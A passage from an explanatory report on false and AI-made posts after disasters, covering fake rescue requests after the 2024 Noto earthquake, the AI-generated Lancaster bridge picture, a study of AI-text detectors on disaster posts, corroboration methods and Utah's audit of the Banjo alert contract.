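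NICT identified no false requests in Wajima, but this also does not show that there were none, since the arrested man had placed his imaginary family there. A random 10% sample would miss all of a dozen posts about 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12), so it may have missed all of his. Or it may have included some that nobody had contradicted.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) includes a much larger number, which is also in circulation. In a list of posts containing false information, it cites X's count of about 21,000 posts related to rescue requests. This number is more likely to count posts about rescue requests than false requests alone, because the same list includes 100,000 posts that merely mentioned an "artificial earthquake", and NICT's sample implies only about 11,000 rescue requests, true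 or false, on the first day.

### Kumamoto, eight years earlier

NICT had run the same analysis for the earthquakes that struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in April 2016. D-SUMM's method extracted 19,095 disaster reports from the 24 hours after the main shock, including 573 rescue requests. NICT identified one of the requests, about 0.2%, as false. Rescue requests overall also rose from 3.0% of disaster reports in Kumamoto to 6.5% in Noto.

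According to Torisawa's detailed figures, the 0.2% compares one false request made after the foreshock with 573 requests made after the main shock, for which NICT found no false ones. The count was also likely to be low because NICT checked only requests that someone had contradicted, and in Kumamoto there was only one. It could therefore have missed hoaxes that nobody noticed. Still, Torisawa's conclusion that false requests have very probably increased is reasonable, given the large gap between 1 and 104.

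About half an hour after the first Kumamoto earthquake in 2016, a man posted a photograph of a lion in a street and wrote that it had escaped from the city's zoo. Users shared the post more than 20,000 times within an hour, and many worried residents called the zoo, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a nippon.com article about a book by the journalist Jun Hori. The man said it was a joke. By 2024, people could also earn money from posts that attracted a large audience.

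### Payment for views, and other motives

In August 2023, X began to share advertising revenue with users who met conditions such as having 500 followers and 5 million views in three months. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* links this scheme to the copied posts after the Noto earthquake, many of which came from accounts that did not normally post in Japanese. Pleas for rescue are well suited to gaining views, because readers feel they ought to share them and copying one takes seconds. Japanese users call accounts that post this way "impression zombies". Hori estimates that a few million views earn only about 10,000 yen, or roughly $70.

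Shibuya and Nakazato (2024), two University of Tokyo researchers, measured the copying in *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*. They collected 2.3 million Japanese posts containing the word "earthquake" from the first two and a half days. Among posts that also used terms linked with false information, such as "#SOS" or "artificial earthquake", they looked for similar texts from at least ten accounts. They found 3,938 copied posts in 54 groups, the largest with 1,742 copies. Judging by profile language, non-Japanese speakers posted 91.9% of the copies, although Japanese speakers posted 83.2% of all the earthquake posts.

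Besides false rescue requests, these preliminary figures include messages of sympathy, videos of an old tsunami, and posts about a collision between two aircraft at Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January. The researchers collected the data three weeks after the earthquake, so they missed any posts that users or X had already deleted, which probably included many of the worst.

People also posted false pleas for reasons other than payment for views. Some described an emergency, invited readers to send a private message with a solution, and then asked for a money transfer. The man from Saitama told police that he had wanted a lot of responses. Other people copied pleas because they hoped to help, and Ryall notes in *Fake posts about Japan earthquake put spotlight on nuisance actors, scammers* that they made the false ones look more legitimate. Shibuya and Nakazato had two people assign motives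 to a set of known false posts, but those labels are guesses, because someone who copies a plea to make money may publish exactly the same words as someone who copies it out of concern.

View-seeking posts also hindered people looking for real information. In the Mitsubishi Research Institute questionnaire, about 36% of residents had seen posts they took to be view-seeking, and 37% of those residents said the posts had made it harder to find information or check on others. Among people who had only been visiting the worst-hit towns, 76% of those who had seen such posts said the same. Visitors are less likely than residents to notice that a district named in a post does not exist.

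### Three warning signs

The researchers noticed that false requests often had identical wording, named districts that do not exist, or came from accounts that appeared to be abroad. Each of these signs can help someone decide which posts to examine first, but deleting every post that has one would also delete genuine requests.

Checking addresses against a list was enough to expose all eight false requests in Suzu, but it would not have caught the man who copied an address from a map. It might also reject a request from a real victim who mistyped a street or used a local name for a neighbourhood.

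The language of an account is a weaker sign. Someone with a profile in English or Urdu could be a foreign resident of Noto or a relative abroad who has just had a call from there. Shibuya and Nakazato also looked at the earliest post in each group of copies, which was probably the original. Users who did not appear to be Japanese speakers wrote 55.1% of these earliest posts, far less than their share of the copies. Software that discarded such accounts would remove most of the copies but leave many of the original posts.

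Identical wording shows that people copied a post, but not whether the first version was true. Strangers copied real pleas too, because they believed them. After software has grouped the copies, someone still has to look for the first author.

### Why copies are not confirmation

Counting reports makes sense when each one comes from somebody who could see the house. Let R be the probability that a person would post the report if the emergency were real, divided by the probability that they would post it if it were not. If the reports are independent,

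Odds after the reports = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × R₃ ...

Suppose an officer thinks a plea is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Three neighbours then write separately that someone is trapped, and each is five times as likely to write this if the plea is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, a probability of 99%. Now suppose the three posts come from strangers who copied the plea. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so their posts don't change the odds and the probability is still 50%. Software that treats the strangers' posts like the neighbours' will put it at 99%.

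Many copies can even be a reason to doubt a plea. If people who want views copy the most dramatic pleas, and invented pleas are more dramatic, R falls below 1 and each copy should slightly reduce the officer's confidence. A family that managed one post before its phone died would have a single report, while the largest group that Shibuya and Nakazato found had 1,742.

False posts could distort a map of where people need rescue. Nanao had 101 rescue posts, so it would appear to have about a third as many people in danger as Wajima. NICT judged 96 of those posts false, which leaves five, fewer than 2% of Wajima's total.

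Ranking by volume also gives people a reason to copy posts. "Artificial earthquake" trended on X on 1 January, and Shibuya and Nakazato suspect that this attracted more posts with the phrase. Copied posts used it as a tag even when they were about something else. If a public list of emergencies ranked pleas by the number of posts, anyone could move a plea to the top by copying it.

### How D-SUMM handled contradictions

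NICT opened a live version of DISAANA, its first system of this kind, to the public in April 2015 and added D-SUMM in October 2016 (NICT, *大規模災害時の膨大な被災報告を人工知能で瞬時に整理・要約*, 2016). A D-SUMM user chose a prefecture or town, and the software sorted reports from there into categories, such as rescue and fire, and put them on a map.

For each report, D-SUMM also searched for posts that contradicted it, such as "nobody is asking for help there" or "that rescue request is a hoax". When it found one, it left the report on the screen and added a caution mark. Torisawa had the impression that this check had caught most of the famous hoaxes in earlier disasters.

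NICT estimated that 104 of the 254 marked requests after the Noto earthquake were false, giving the mark a precision of 41%. Every marked request in Suzu and Nanao was apparently false, but NICT could not identify any false ones among the 150 in Wajima. Five posts triggered all the marks in Wajima. Torisawa reports that, for the first time since D-SUMM began operating, people were denouncing true posts as hoaxes. An operator who hid every marked request would have missed about half of the requests from Wajima, the city with the most destroyed homes.

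A denial on social media therefore needs corroboration as much as a plea does. The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a request is genuine, because D-SUMM could add one only after somebody had written a denial, and Torisawa's table lists only 15 contradicting posts in the Noto sample. NICT did not check the unmarked requests, so the method's recall is unknown. Keeping marked posts visible was still the right design, because it left the decision to a person who could telephone or look for other evidence.

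The tools had been useful before. During heavy rain in July 2017, officials in Oita Prefecture used DISAANA and D-SUMM and sent more staff to Hita and Nakatsu, where many people were posting about damage. A post was the first report that a railway bridge had washed away, and the railway company did not know until someone passed the post on. But one official said it was still hard to judge which posts were urgent.

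D-SUMM certainly displayed false rescue requests after the Noto earthquake, but no crew is known to have gone out because of a false request relayed by D-SUMM or another Japanese monitoring tool. The documented false requests arrived by telephone. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the municipal staff in the survey had little time to consult such tools. NICT ended the public trial of D-SUMM in March 2024.

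### Asking known people instead

Another approach is to collect reports from people the authorities already know. NICT developed a chatbot called SOCDA with the weather company Weathernews and a government disaster research institute. It runs on the messaging app LINE, asks users what they can see, and collects their answers for local officials. A town can restrict it to registered reporters, such as members of the volunteer fire brigade. Weathernews sells a service based on it, which 120 local governments were using by December 2023, according to Torisawa.

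This should eliminate most of the copied pleas from strangers, but it leaves a gap in coverage wherever no registered reporter lives or the network is down. About half of the organisations interviewed after the earthquake had suffered network damage. Using a familiar app does not by itself prevent misinformation, either. Staff told Mitsubishi Research Institute that wrong times and places for distributing supplies spread through open neighbourhood groups on LINE. Some of those messages had been correct until the schedule changed.

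### The earthquakes of December 2025 and April 2026

News reports on two later earthquakes describe plenty of false information but no new false rescue requests. After a strong earthquake off Aomori Prefecture in December 2025, Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025) describes claims of an artificial earthquake, old tsunami footage and fake news videos that appear to be AI-made. Its only example of a false plea for help is the one from 2024. Jiji Press' *False Info Spreads on Social Media after Japan Quake* (2026) describes similar rumours after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off the Sanriku coast in April 2026. By the next day, more than 6,000 posts had mentioned an artificial earthquake, though about a fifth of them warned others against the claim.

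Two news articles are not enough to establish that nobody posted a false plea. The Sanriku earthquake also shook the land less. It reached the fourth-highest level on Japan's intensity scale, while the Noto earthquake reached the highest. Fewer people were likely to be trapped, so an invented victim would have been less believable and a copied plea harder to find. Nobody appears to have repeated NICT's count for either earthquake.

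## The Lancaster bridge picture and the search for AI-made posts

The false pleas after the Noto earthquake were short texts that anyone could have typed, but in December 2025 a picture probably made with AI stopped trains in north-west England for an hour and a half. In an experiment published in September 2026, ready-made software for detecting AI-made posts could barely tell AI-written disaster posts from human ones.

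### The night of 3 December 2025

At 11:23 p.m. on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake struck near Silverdale, on the Lancashire coast. People felt it across Lancashire and the southern Lake District, and some feared an accident at the Heysham nuclear power station, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025). The police reported no injuries or damage.

A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster partly collapsed. Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, gives the fullest timeline. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, became aware of the picture at 12:30 a.m., about an hour after the earthquake. It immediately stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at around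 2 a.m. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, and the effects reached as far as Scotland.

Nobody has established who made the picture or how. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* logs the case as an AI incident, but CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes the picture's precise origin as unverified. The British Transport Police said they were not investigating.

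No detection software is known to have been involved. Oxley writes in *How AI hoaxes could move markets* that someone reported the picture to Network Rail. The case is therefore evidence of how an agency responds to a false post, but it provides no information about the error rate of any alert system.

The transport minister Hendy (2025) said in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. In such cases its response teams can warn drivers to go slowly, stop trains and send staff to inspect. At the same time, they compare the report with what drivers have seen, camera footage, monitoring systems on the structure and "digital analytics", which Hendy did not explain. He also did not say which of these tools the teams used at Lancaster or how long each took.

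### Was it a mistake to stop the trains?

The technology site Futurism wrote that rail officials took the picture at face value. But stopping the trains doesn't show that they believed it. Let p be the probability that the bridge was unsafe, C the cost of stopping trains for the inspection, and L the loss if a train ran onto a collapsed bridge. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose the delays cost £100,000 and an accident would cost £100 million. These figures are invented, but the ratio is not extreme. At those costs, stopping the trains is right whenever the chance of damage is above 1 in 1,000, so a controller who was 99% sure the picture was fake should still have stopped them.

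The hour also limited the disruption. The rail expert Tony Miles told the BBC that most of the trains affected were freight or sleeper services. Sleepers usually run slowly so that passengers can rest, which means the trains can speed up to recover lost time.

There were reasonable grounds to doubt the picture. Wiberg notes in *Recent Earthquake Activity in Silverdale* that earthquakes of this size do not generally cause damage in Britain. A collapsed bridge was therefore unlikely. Naomi Owusu, who runs the live-publishing company Tickaroo, also pointed to visible faults in the picture, including unnaturally strong light, stones that looked too fresh and a missing metal fence. She argued that staff need a clear way to check such pictures before they act, but added that she did not know the railway's procedures.

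Checking the picture first would have left trains running over the bridge in the meantime. Owusu herself said that no single fault proved it fake, and a controller at half past midnight could hardly have been expected to spot the kind of signs that people with more time have missed. Five large British news organisations published pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan that were very likely made with AI, according to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025).

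A stronger objection is that if any picture of a broken bridge stops a railway, anyone with an image generator can stop one. The same picture at 8 a.m. would have delayed many more people. Pictures of twenty bridges would require twenty inspections, and after a more powerful earthquake the engineers doing them might be needed at a bridge that really was damaged. Network Rail complained that hoaxes add to the workload of its frontline teams.

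Given what the controllers knew, they were right to stop the trains, so the objection is a reason to make checks faster rather than to leave trains running. It is harder to judge whether the line needed to stay closed for 90 minutes. A driver may have crossed the bridge since the earthquake, or a camera may have shown it, but no public account covers this.

### AI-made material in the disasters of 2026

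Floods in Fannin County, Georgia, in November 2026 led to 97 water rescues but no deaths (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Fannin County reports zero fatalities after 97 water rescues following floods*, 2026). A few days later, officials were also rebutting false online claims about the cause of the flooding (Lupiani, *North Georgia flooding*, 2026). County emergency managers blamed AI-generated misinformation for complicating the recovery, according to the Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026). The Atlanta Focal is a minor outlet, and it is unclear how much of the false material was made with AI.

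Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-checking article from September, describes another kind of fake, a run of viral AI-made videos that each give an alarming weather alert for one US state. If thousands of people share and discuss an invented storm in Oregon, burst detection software may raise an alert for Oregon. Checking that alert against the weather service's own list of warnings would expose the fake almost at once.

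Many disaster rumours do not depend on AI. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up. It opens with the 2023 fires on Maui, in Hawaii, which thousands of people shared claims that the government had started with a laser. Others wrote that the Federal Emergency Management Agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, a rumour that could discourage survivors from asking for help.

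AI makes such material easier to produce, according to NPR's *AI-powered software is helping misinformation spread after disasters* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025) recommends that platforms and emergency managers show people examples of common fakes, such as exaggerated footage of damage and invented official warnings, before the storm or fire season. This may reduce sharing, but it doesn't help a dispatcher decide what to do about a particular post.

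No rescue crew is publicly known to have been sent out because of an AI-written request. The danger is plausible, however, because a language model can easily write a hundred differently worded pleas. The copied pleas after the Noto earthquake often had identical wording, which software can group, but differently worded pleas could look like reports from separate witnesses.

### How CrisisFake tested the detectors

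Zhou and Zhan built the CrisisFake dataset to find out whether software can recognise AI-written disaster posts from the text alone. They started with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey, a 2014 earthquake in California and the 2013 haze in Singapore. They made three further versions of each post, for a total of 12,000 texts. The AI versions came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One set, about an earthquake in Mexico, shows the differences:

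- **Original:** a person wrote, "In Mexico the number of victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319".
- **Proofread:** the model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation, so "grown up to" became "grown to".
- **AI-written:** the model received a list of facts taken from the original, but not its wording, and wrote, "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say".
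- **Emotional:** the model added fear, sadness, anger or hope to the AI-written version. Here it put "A worrying development:" in front.

The first two versions count as human and the other two as AI. All four versions in a set have the same subject, so a detector can't score well by associating one disaster with human posts and another with AI posts. In 7% of the sets, the proofread and AI-written versions are identical, so no detector could tell them apart.

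The researchers tried three kinds of ready-made detection with models from several families, such as Llama and Gemma, which made 14 configurations. One kind simply asks a language model whether a person or an AI wrote the post. The other two use the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and that AI text tends to consist of words that models find likely. Fast-DetectGPT calculates

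Score = (Σℓ − Σμ) ÷ √Σν

For each token (a word or part of a word), ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The expected value of ℓ at that position is μ, and its variance is ν. A high score means that the text is more predictable than expected, which suggests AI. Binoculars compares how unpredictable the text is to one model with how unpredictable a second model's predictions are to that same model. Both methods add up small clues over many words, but the original posts averaged only 15 words.

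### Reading an AUROC

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same measure as the AUC used to test AIDR. The curve plots the share of AI posts a detector flags against the share of human posts it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen AI post scores higher than a randomly chosen human one.

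Suppose a detector gives three AI posts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two human posts scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each AI post with each human post gives six pairs, and the AI post has the higher score in four of them. The AUROC is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An agency also needs to know what happens at one fixed threshold. Zhou and Zhan chose thresholds on a separate set of 6,000 texts from other disasters, so that a detector would flag at most 5% of human posts there. They then applied the same thresholds to the 12,000 test texts. The table also includes OSM-Det, a detector that its developers had trained on social media posts:

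| Detector | AUROC | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, five configurations | 0.421–0.517 | 1.5–3.3% | 1.6–3.3% |
| Binoculars, five configurations | 0.417–0.492 | 1.6–3.2% | 1.4–2.9% |
| Asking a language model, four configurations | 0.402–0.517 | 0.8–3.6% | 1.4–5.5% |
| OSM-Det as released | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det retrained on disaster posts | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

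The best recall among the 14 configurations was 3.6%, from prompting the Qwen model, which also flagged 5.5% of the human-written posts. Flagging 5.5% of all posts at random would have done better, catching about 5.5% of the AI-made ones. The AI-made posts came from Qwen's own family of models, but this made no difference.

Most configurations scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate AI posts as more human than real ones. Reversing the worst score, 0.402, would give 0.598, which is still weak, and the reversal might not hold for text from another model.

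Lowering the threshold catches more AI posts but does not help separate them from human ones. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed AI texts on the separate texts, the Llama model flagged 99.7% of AI posts and 99.8% of human ones. An agency that discarded flagged posts at that setting would lose almost all the human posts too.

The language models in the experiment's detectors were all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test any commercial detector. The best models of late 2026 might judge authorship better, but they can also write more convincing posts than Qwen2.5-7B. The test posts also don't represent rescue requests well. About 79% contain a link, and the Mexican example repeats a death toll from the news, whereas a person trapped in a house usually describes what is around them.

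### Why the retrained detector looked better than it was

Retraining OSM-Det raised its AUROC from 0.521 to 0.817. The researchers kept the part of the program that turns text into numbers and trained a new final step on 900 sets of posts from 23 other disasters. They compared 312 versions of this step on another 300 sets and used the 12,000 test texts only at the end. This was a careful test by the usual standards, and the improvement seemed to hold for unseen disasters.

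Zhou and Zhan then checked what the detector had learned. They counted simple features in each version of the posts, and the proofread posts closely matched the originals:

| Feature | Original | AI-written | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RT" without a user name | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Mention of another user | 42.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Hashtag | 46.0% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Link | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
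| Long dash | 0.8% | 0.3% | 21.3% |
| Average length in words | 15.3 | 12.8 | 17.3 |

Some of these differences came from how the researchers prepared the data. For example, the model sometimes invented user names, and removing them left "RT", the old mark of a repost, on its own. A lone "RT" is a sure sign of AI in this dataset, but it would not be one elsewhere. Links were equally common in every version, so their presence did not help identify AI-made posts.

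The researchers trained a very simple classifier on seven counts from each post: the five marks in the table, words and characters. Without using the posts' wording, it separated original posts from AI-written ones with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.733 for the retrained OSM-Det, a neural network.

Finally, they removed the links, mentions, hashtags, lone "RT"s and dashes from all the texts and repeated the retraining. The AUROC for original against AI-written posts fell from 0.733 to 0.594. Since 0.5 is chance, the share of the detector's advantage that disappeared was

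(0.733 − 0.594) ÷ (0.733 − 0.5) = 60%

The score on all four versions together fell from 0.817 to 0.735. Some signal remained, but it may have little to do with authorship. The researchers did not make the posts equally long, and the detector could also tell emotional AI posts from plain ones, even though both have the same author.

Emotional wording also changed the results of ready-made detectors. At the low-false-positive setting, Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma flagged 3.0% of the plain AI posts but only 1.1% of the emotional ones. A short phrase such as "A worrying development" was enough for some posts to escape detection. Someone inventing a plea would probably include strong emotion anyway.

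Even if its reported results are taken at face value, the retrained detector would be hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 incoming posts were AI-written, it would flag 28 of them and miss the other 72. It would also flag about 168 human posts, so only one in seven flagged posts would be AI-written.

### Why authorship is the wrong question

A dispatcher needs to know whether somebody is in danger at an address, which, as Zhou and Zhan stress, is a separate question from whether a person or an AI system wrote the post. People invented victims after the Noto earthquake, and an AI system can repeat an official warning accurately. A foreign worker who doesn't speak the local language may ask a chatbot to translate a real plea for help.

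Suppose an agency receives 100 true pleas and 100 false ones. AI wrote half of the false pleas, and people used AI to translate or correct 20 of the true ones. A perfect detector of AI use would flag 70 pleas, including those 20 true ones. If the agency discarded every flagged pleas, it would lose the 20 true ones and still have 50 false ones among the 130 it kept. A better detector would not solve this problem, because this one made no mistakes.

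In the experiment, light proofreading hardly changed most scores, and the retrained OSM-Det could not distinguish proofread posts from originals (AUROC 0.504). People are therefore unlikely to be flagged just because a phone corrected their spelling. However, the proofreading model had left about half of the originals unchanged, and the experiment did not test translation, in which AI produces nearly every word.

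Watermarks added to text or pictures as an AI produces them, and signed records of where a file came from, would be better evidence of origin than writing style. They work only if AI companies or platforms cooperate, and editing can weaken them. A watermark also could not show whether the bridge in Lancaster was standing or whether a translated plea was true.

Chatbots aren't a safe way to check whether a picture is real either. The BBC put the Lancaster picture through one, and it pointed out signs of manipulation. But a month earlier Grok, xAI's chatbot, had told users that an AI-generated picture of a man injured in a train attack in England appeared genuine. Google Lens wrongly described the same picture as coming from a BBC report, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The BBC got much better evidence in Lancaster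 by sending a reporter to look at the bridge.

### Checking the claim instead

Zhou and Zhan conclude that an AI detector can at most be one uncertain signal in deciding what to examine first, and that trust should depend on corroboration. Agencies can get corroboration in several ways. The times for seismographs and the Lancaster inspection come from real operations, while the others are rough estimates because agencies rarely publish how long their checks take.

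| Check | What it can establish | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera | Whether a road or bridge looks intact | Under 5 minutes if a camera covers the place | Darkness, smoke or a power cut |
| Maps and older pictures | Whether the place exists and matches the post | 5 to 15 minutes | A hoaxer can use a real address or alter a real photograph |
| Call or message to the sender | Who is there and what they need | 2 to 10 minutes if they answer | No number, a flat battery or a convincing liar |
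| Independent witness | What someone else can see | 5 to 20 minutes | The witness may only have read the post |
| Seismograph | Whether and where the ground shook | 2 to 20 minutes for a location | Cannot show the state of one building |
| New satellite image | Damage across a wide area | Hours to days | Cloud, or an image from before the event |
| Inspection | The actual condition of the place | About 90 minutes at Lancaster, including the reopening | Uses a crew that others may need |

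Maps and older pictures are useful for exposing careless fakes. Owusu noted that people who knew the Lancaster area would have questioned the position of a nearby house and the missing fence. But a match with a map or an older picture is weak evidence that a post is real. The man who invented a trapped family in Wajima had copied a real address from a map, and an AI program can add damage to a genuine photograph while leaving the surroundings correct.

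Calling the sender is quick and can reveal what a crew should bring. The caller should ask open questions, such as what the sender can see from the window, and avoid supplying details that a liar could repeat. A new photograph from another angle used to be strong evidence, but image generators have made it weaker. An unanswered call leaves the plea unconfirmed but does not show that it is false, because a phone in a flooded house may have stopped working.

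An independent witness should have seen the place itself, not just the post. For a railway bridge, the best witness may be the driver of the last train across, and for a house, a neighbour whose phone number the agency finds itself. It helps to ask witnesses what they can see before mentioning the claim. A second social media account is weaker evidence, since one person can run several and use AI to write each in a different style.

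Hoaxers can't easily influence sensors, but sensor data is usually less specific than what a dispatcher needs. The magnitude of the Lancashire earthquake made a collapse unlikely without ruling it out. Monitoring equipment on the bridge itself, if there was any, would have been much more useful.

Satellite images arrive too late for most rescues but can correct a damage map. Strick (2026), in *Disaster Data*, describes how to use the images that the satellite company Vantor released after the Nepal floods of August 2026. He first checks the area covered, the time of capture, the cloud cover and the viewing angle, which takes about a minute. One recent image covered the right place but was 94% cloud. The time of capture matters more than the time of publication, because an image released today may predate the flood. The earlier image used for comparison must also be recent, or years of building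 work and seasonal changes in a river may look like flood damage.

An agency can run several checks at once, as Hendy says Network Rail does, so the delay lasts only until one gives a conclusive answer. It may need better evidence to reopen a bridge than to close it, since a dark, blurred camera picture can justify caution but can't show that the track is safe.

The same approach works for the invented Mill Street post about two children and water up to the windows. A river gauge can show within minutes whether the street could be under water. Meanwhile, one staff member asks the poster for a house number and another phones a resident of the street. If the gauge reading is high and a neighbour can see the water, a boat should go, even if a chatbot wrote the post.

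## Utah's contract with Banjo: an alert system bought without a test

In 2019 the state of Utah signed a five-year contract worth about $20.7 million with Banjo, a technology company that had moved there from Las Vegas the year before. Banjo said its software, Live Time, would combine social media posts, camera footage and emergency-call data to detect emergencies as they happened. The attorney general's office, which led the purchase, never verified that the software could do this.

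Live Time was a general public-safety system, and nobody is known to have used it in a disaster. The case still matters to disaster agencies because companies that make similar claims sell them similar products, built on the same kinds of data. These agencies would also find it harder than police would to notice that a product doesn't work. Police would soon discover that a crash detector was missing crashes, but a flood detector can go a year without an alert simply because there has been no flood.

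### What Banjo promised

Banjo began with an app that alerted people when their friends were nearby. By 2019 it was telling Utah's towns that it could detect fires, traffic accidents, shootings and child abductions, according to VICE's *This Small Company Is Turning Utah Into a Surveillance Panopticon*. In return it wanted their data, including camera footage and 911 calls. The state contract described a "live artificial intelligence" that could analyse and validate thousands of sources at once, Deseret News reported.

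The state first hired Banjo in November 2018, for $750,000 and without competing bids. A member of the attorney general's staff asked Banjo to help explain why it had effectively no competition, according to emails obtained for The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah company Banjo is building a massive surveillance system* (2020). Other companies could bid for the 2019 contract, but the committee comparing the bids relied on each company's claims.

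By March 2020 there was still little sign that Live Time worked. The attorney general's office could not name a real case in which it had helped, and some police departments that had signed up told VICE they had not used it. Park City's police said they had used it to track burglaries and hit-and-run accidents, while Ogden's had no clear success to report. The state had a right to audit Banjo's performance, but officials had not worked out how.

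Banjo's main evidence was a child-abduction drill in 2018. Its lobbyist told a city council that a police staff of 100 had taken eight hours to recover the simulated victim, while Banjo had located the child in 27 seconds. The state auditor, John Dougall, later said that Banjo had given its time as eight minutes. Banjo's two times may measure different things, but the attorney general's office had not checked either.

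Even a true time of 27 seconds would have been weak evidence for an alert system. Everyone in the drill knew that a child was missing, so the drill could test a search but not how often the software would report abductions that had never happened. Utah's transport department had more than a thousand traffic cameras. If each had caused one false abduction alert a month, staff would have received more than 24,000 in two years. The attorney general's office said there had been no major kidnapping in the previous two years, so there might have been no true alerts in that time.

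The drill was even less relevant to Live Time's later uses, because finding a particular car on camera is little evidence of how well software recognises a fire. The transport department at first allowed Banjo to use its cameras only for child abductions, but in December 2019 it extended the permission to all "emergency event detection".

### What the auditors found

The state suspended the contract in April 2020 because the technology publication OneZero had reported that Banjo's founder was once involved with the Ku Klux Klan (KSL, *Utah halts crime-detection deal over company's past KKK ties*). The attorney general, Sean Reyes, asked for an audit of privacy and possible bias. Dougall formed a commission that included police, technology experts and community activists. Banjo demonstrated Live Time to the commission on 12 June 2020.

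Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) compares that demonstration with the company's earlier claims:

| Banjo's claim | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Live detection of events from many sources, including social media and private security data | What appeared to be a dashboard of government data from 911 centres, police agencies and traffic cameras |
| Use of social media | Banjo said it had an agreement to collect Twitter data, but there was no sign of any in Live Time |
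| Artificial intelligence | Banjo said it used no techniques that met the industry definition of AI |
| Success in the abduction drill | Nobody had validated the result, and a skilled operator might have achieved it without AI |

The auditors concluded that the attorney general's office should have verified Banjo's claims before it signed a large contract and encouraged other agencies to open their systems to the company. They also noted that competitors might have offered the functions Live Time actually had. Without verification, a company that honestly offered a good dashboard would have looked worse than one that promised to detect every emergency. The state had paid Banjo more than $3.3 million since 2018, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *State auditors find that Banjo oversold its surveillance tech*.

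Live Time also created a security risk for the 911 centres. Banjo's staff could query some of the centres' databases directly, and Banjo controlled the keys to the encrypted connection. The auditors warned that this access could let someone steal or alter data or insert malicious code. They did not report that anyone had done so, and because Live Time could do so little, they thought Banjo was less likely to have used personal information than previously feared. But a disaster agency should not risk its emergency-call system for an extra source of alerts. The auditors recommended that each centre build its own API that would release only permitted data.

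### What the review could not establish

When the auditors reviewed Live Time, it no longer held any Utah data, so they could not compare its alerts with real incidents or calculate its precision or recall. They relied on the demonstration, a redacted copy of Banjo's bid and conversations with the company and five 911 centres. Live Time may have had functions in early 2020 that nobody showed them in June.

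Banjo's statement about AI should also be treated with some caution, because the commission was looking for algorithmic bias and the company had a reason to play down its algorithms. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that by February 2021 Banjo's chief executive was running a company called safeXai, which said on LinkedIn that it used artificial intelligence. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the product had changed. Utah had bought the software without finding out which description was true.

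Reyes replied that a deeper study would have given a more accurate picture, but that Banjo's leadership had changed and the original data was no longer available. He said Banjo was still building and testing Live Time when the state suspended the contract, and that more data sources were due to be added. His office told The Salt Lake Tribune that the finished system "would have saved lives".

The system may have been unfinished, which would explain why the reviewers saw only a dashboard, but not why the contract described capabilities that the software did not yet have. An agency can reasonably buy unfinished software if it pays in stages and tests the product before each payment. Neither Reyes nor Banjo produced any evidence that the system saved lives.

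### The auditor's twelve guidelines

In February 2021 the commission issued guidelines for government bodies that buy software of this kind. KSL's *Utah audit of Banjo deal highlights concerns with AI, government contracts* lists all twelve. The second column gives the likely effect of each if Utah had followed it in 2019:

| Guideline | Likely effect on the Banjo purchase |
|---|---|
| 1. Limit sharing of sensitive data | Restricted Banjo's access to 911 databases |
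| 2. Minimise data collection and storage | Reduced the amount of data at risk |
| 3. Validate technology claims | **Exposed missing functions before signature** |
| 4. Rely on objective, repeatable metrics | **Ruled out the drill as sufficient evidence** |
| 5. Assess threats | Revealed the insecure database connections |
| 6. Review AI algorithms in depth | **Exposed the apparent lack of AI** |
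| 7. Demonstrate privacy compliance | Clarified how Banjo removed personal details |
| 8. Review steps against discrimination | Raised the question of which areas had cameras |
| 9. Plan ongoing validation | Exposed poor performance, but only after signature |
| 10. Obtain consent from people in training data | Little effect |
| 11. Vet key staff | Uncertain, because Reyes said the founder's records were sealed or beyond a background check |
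| 12. Check management and finances | Little effect on the question of accuracy |

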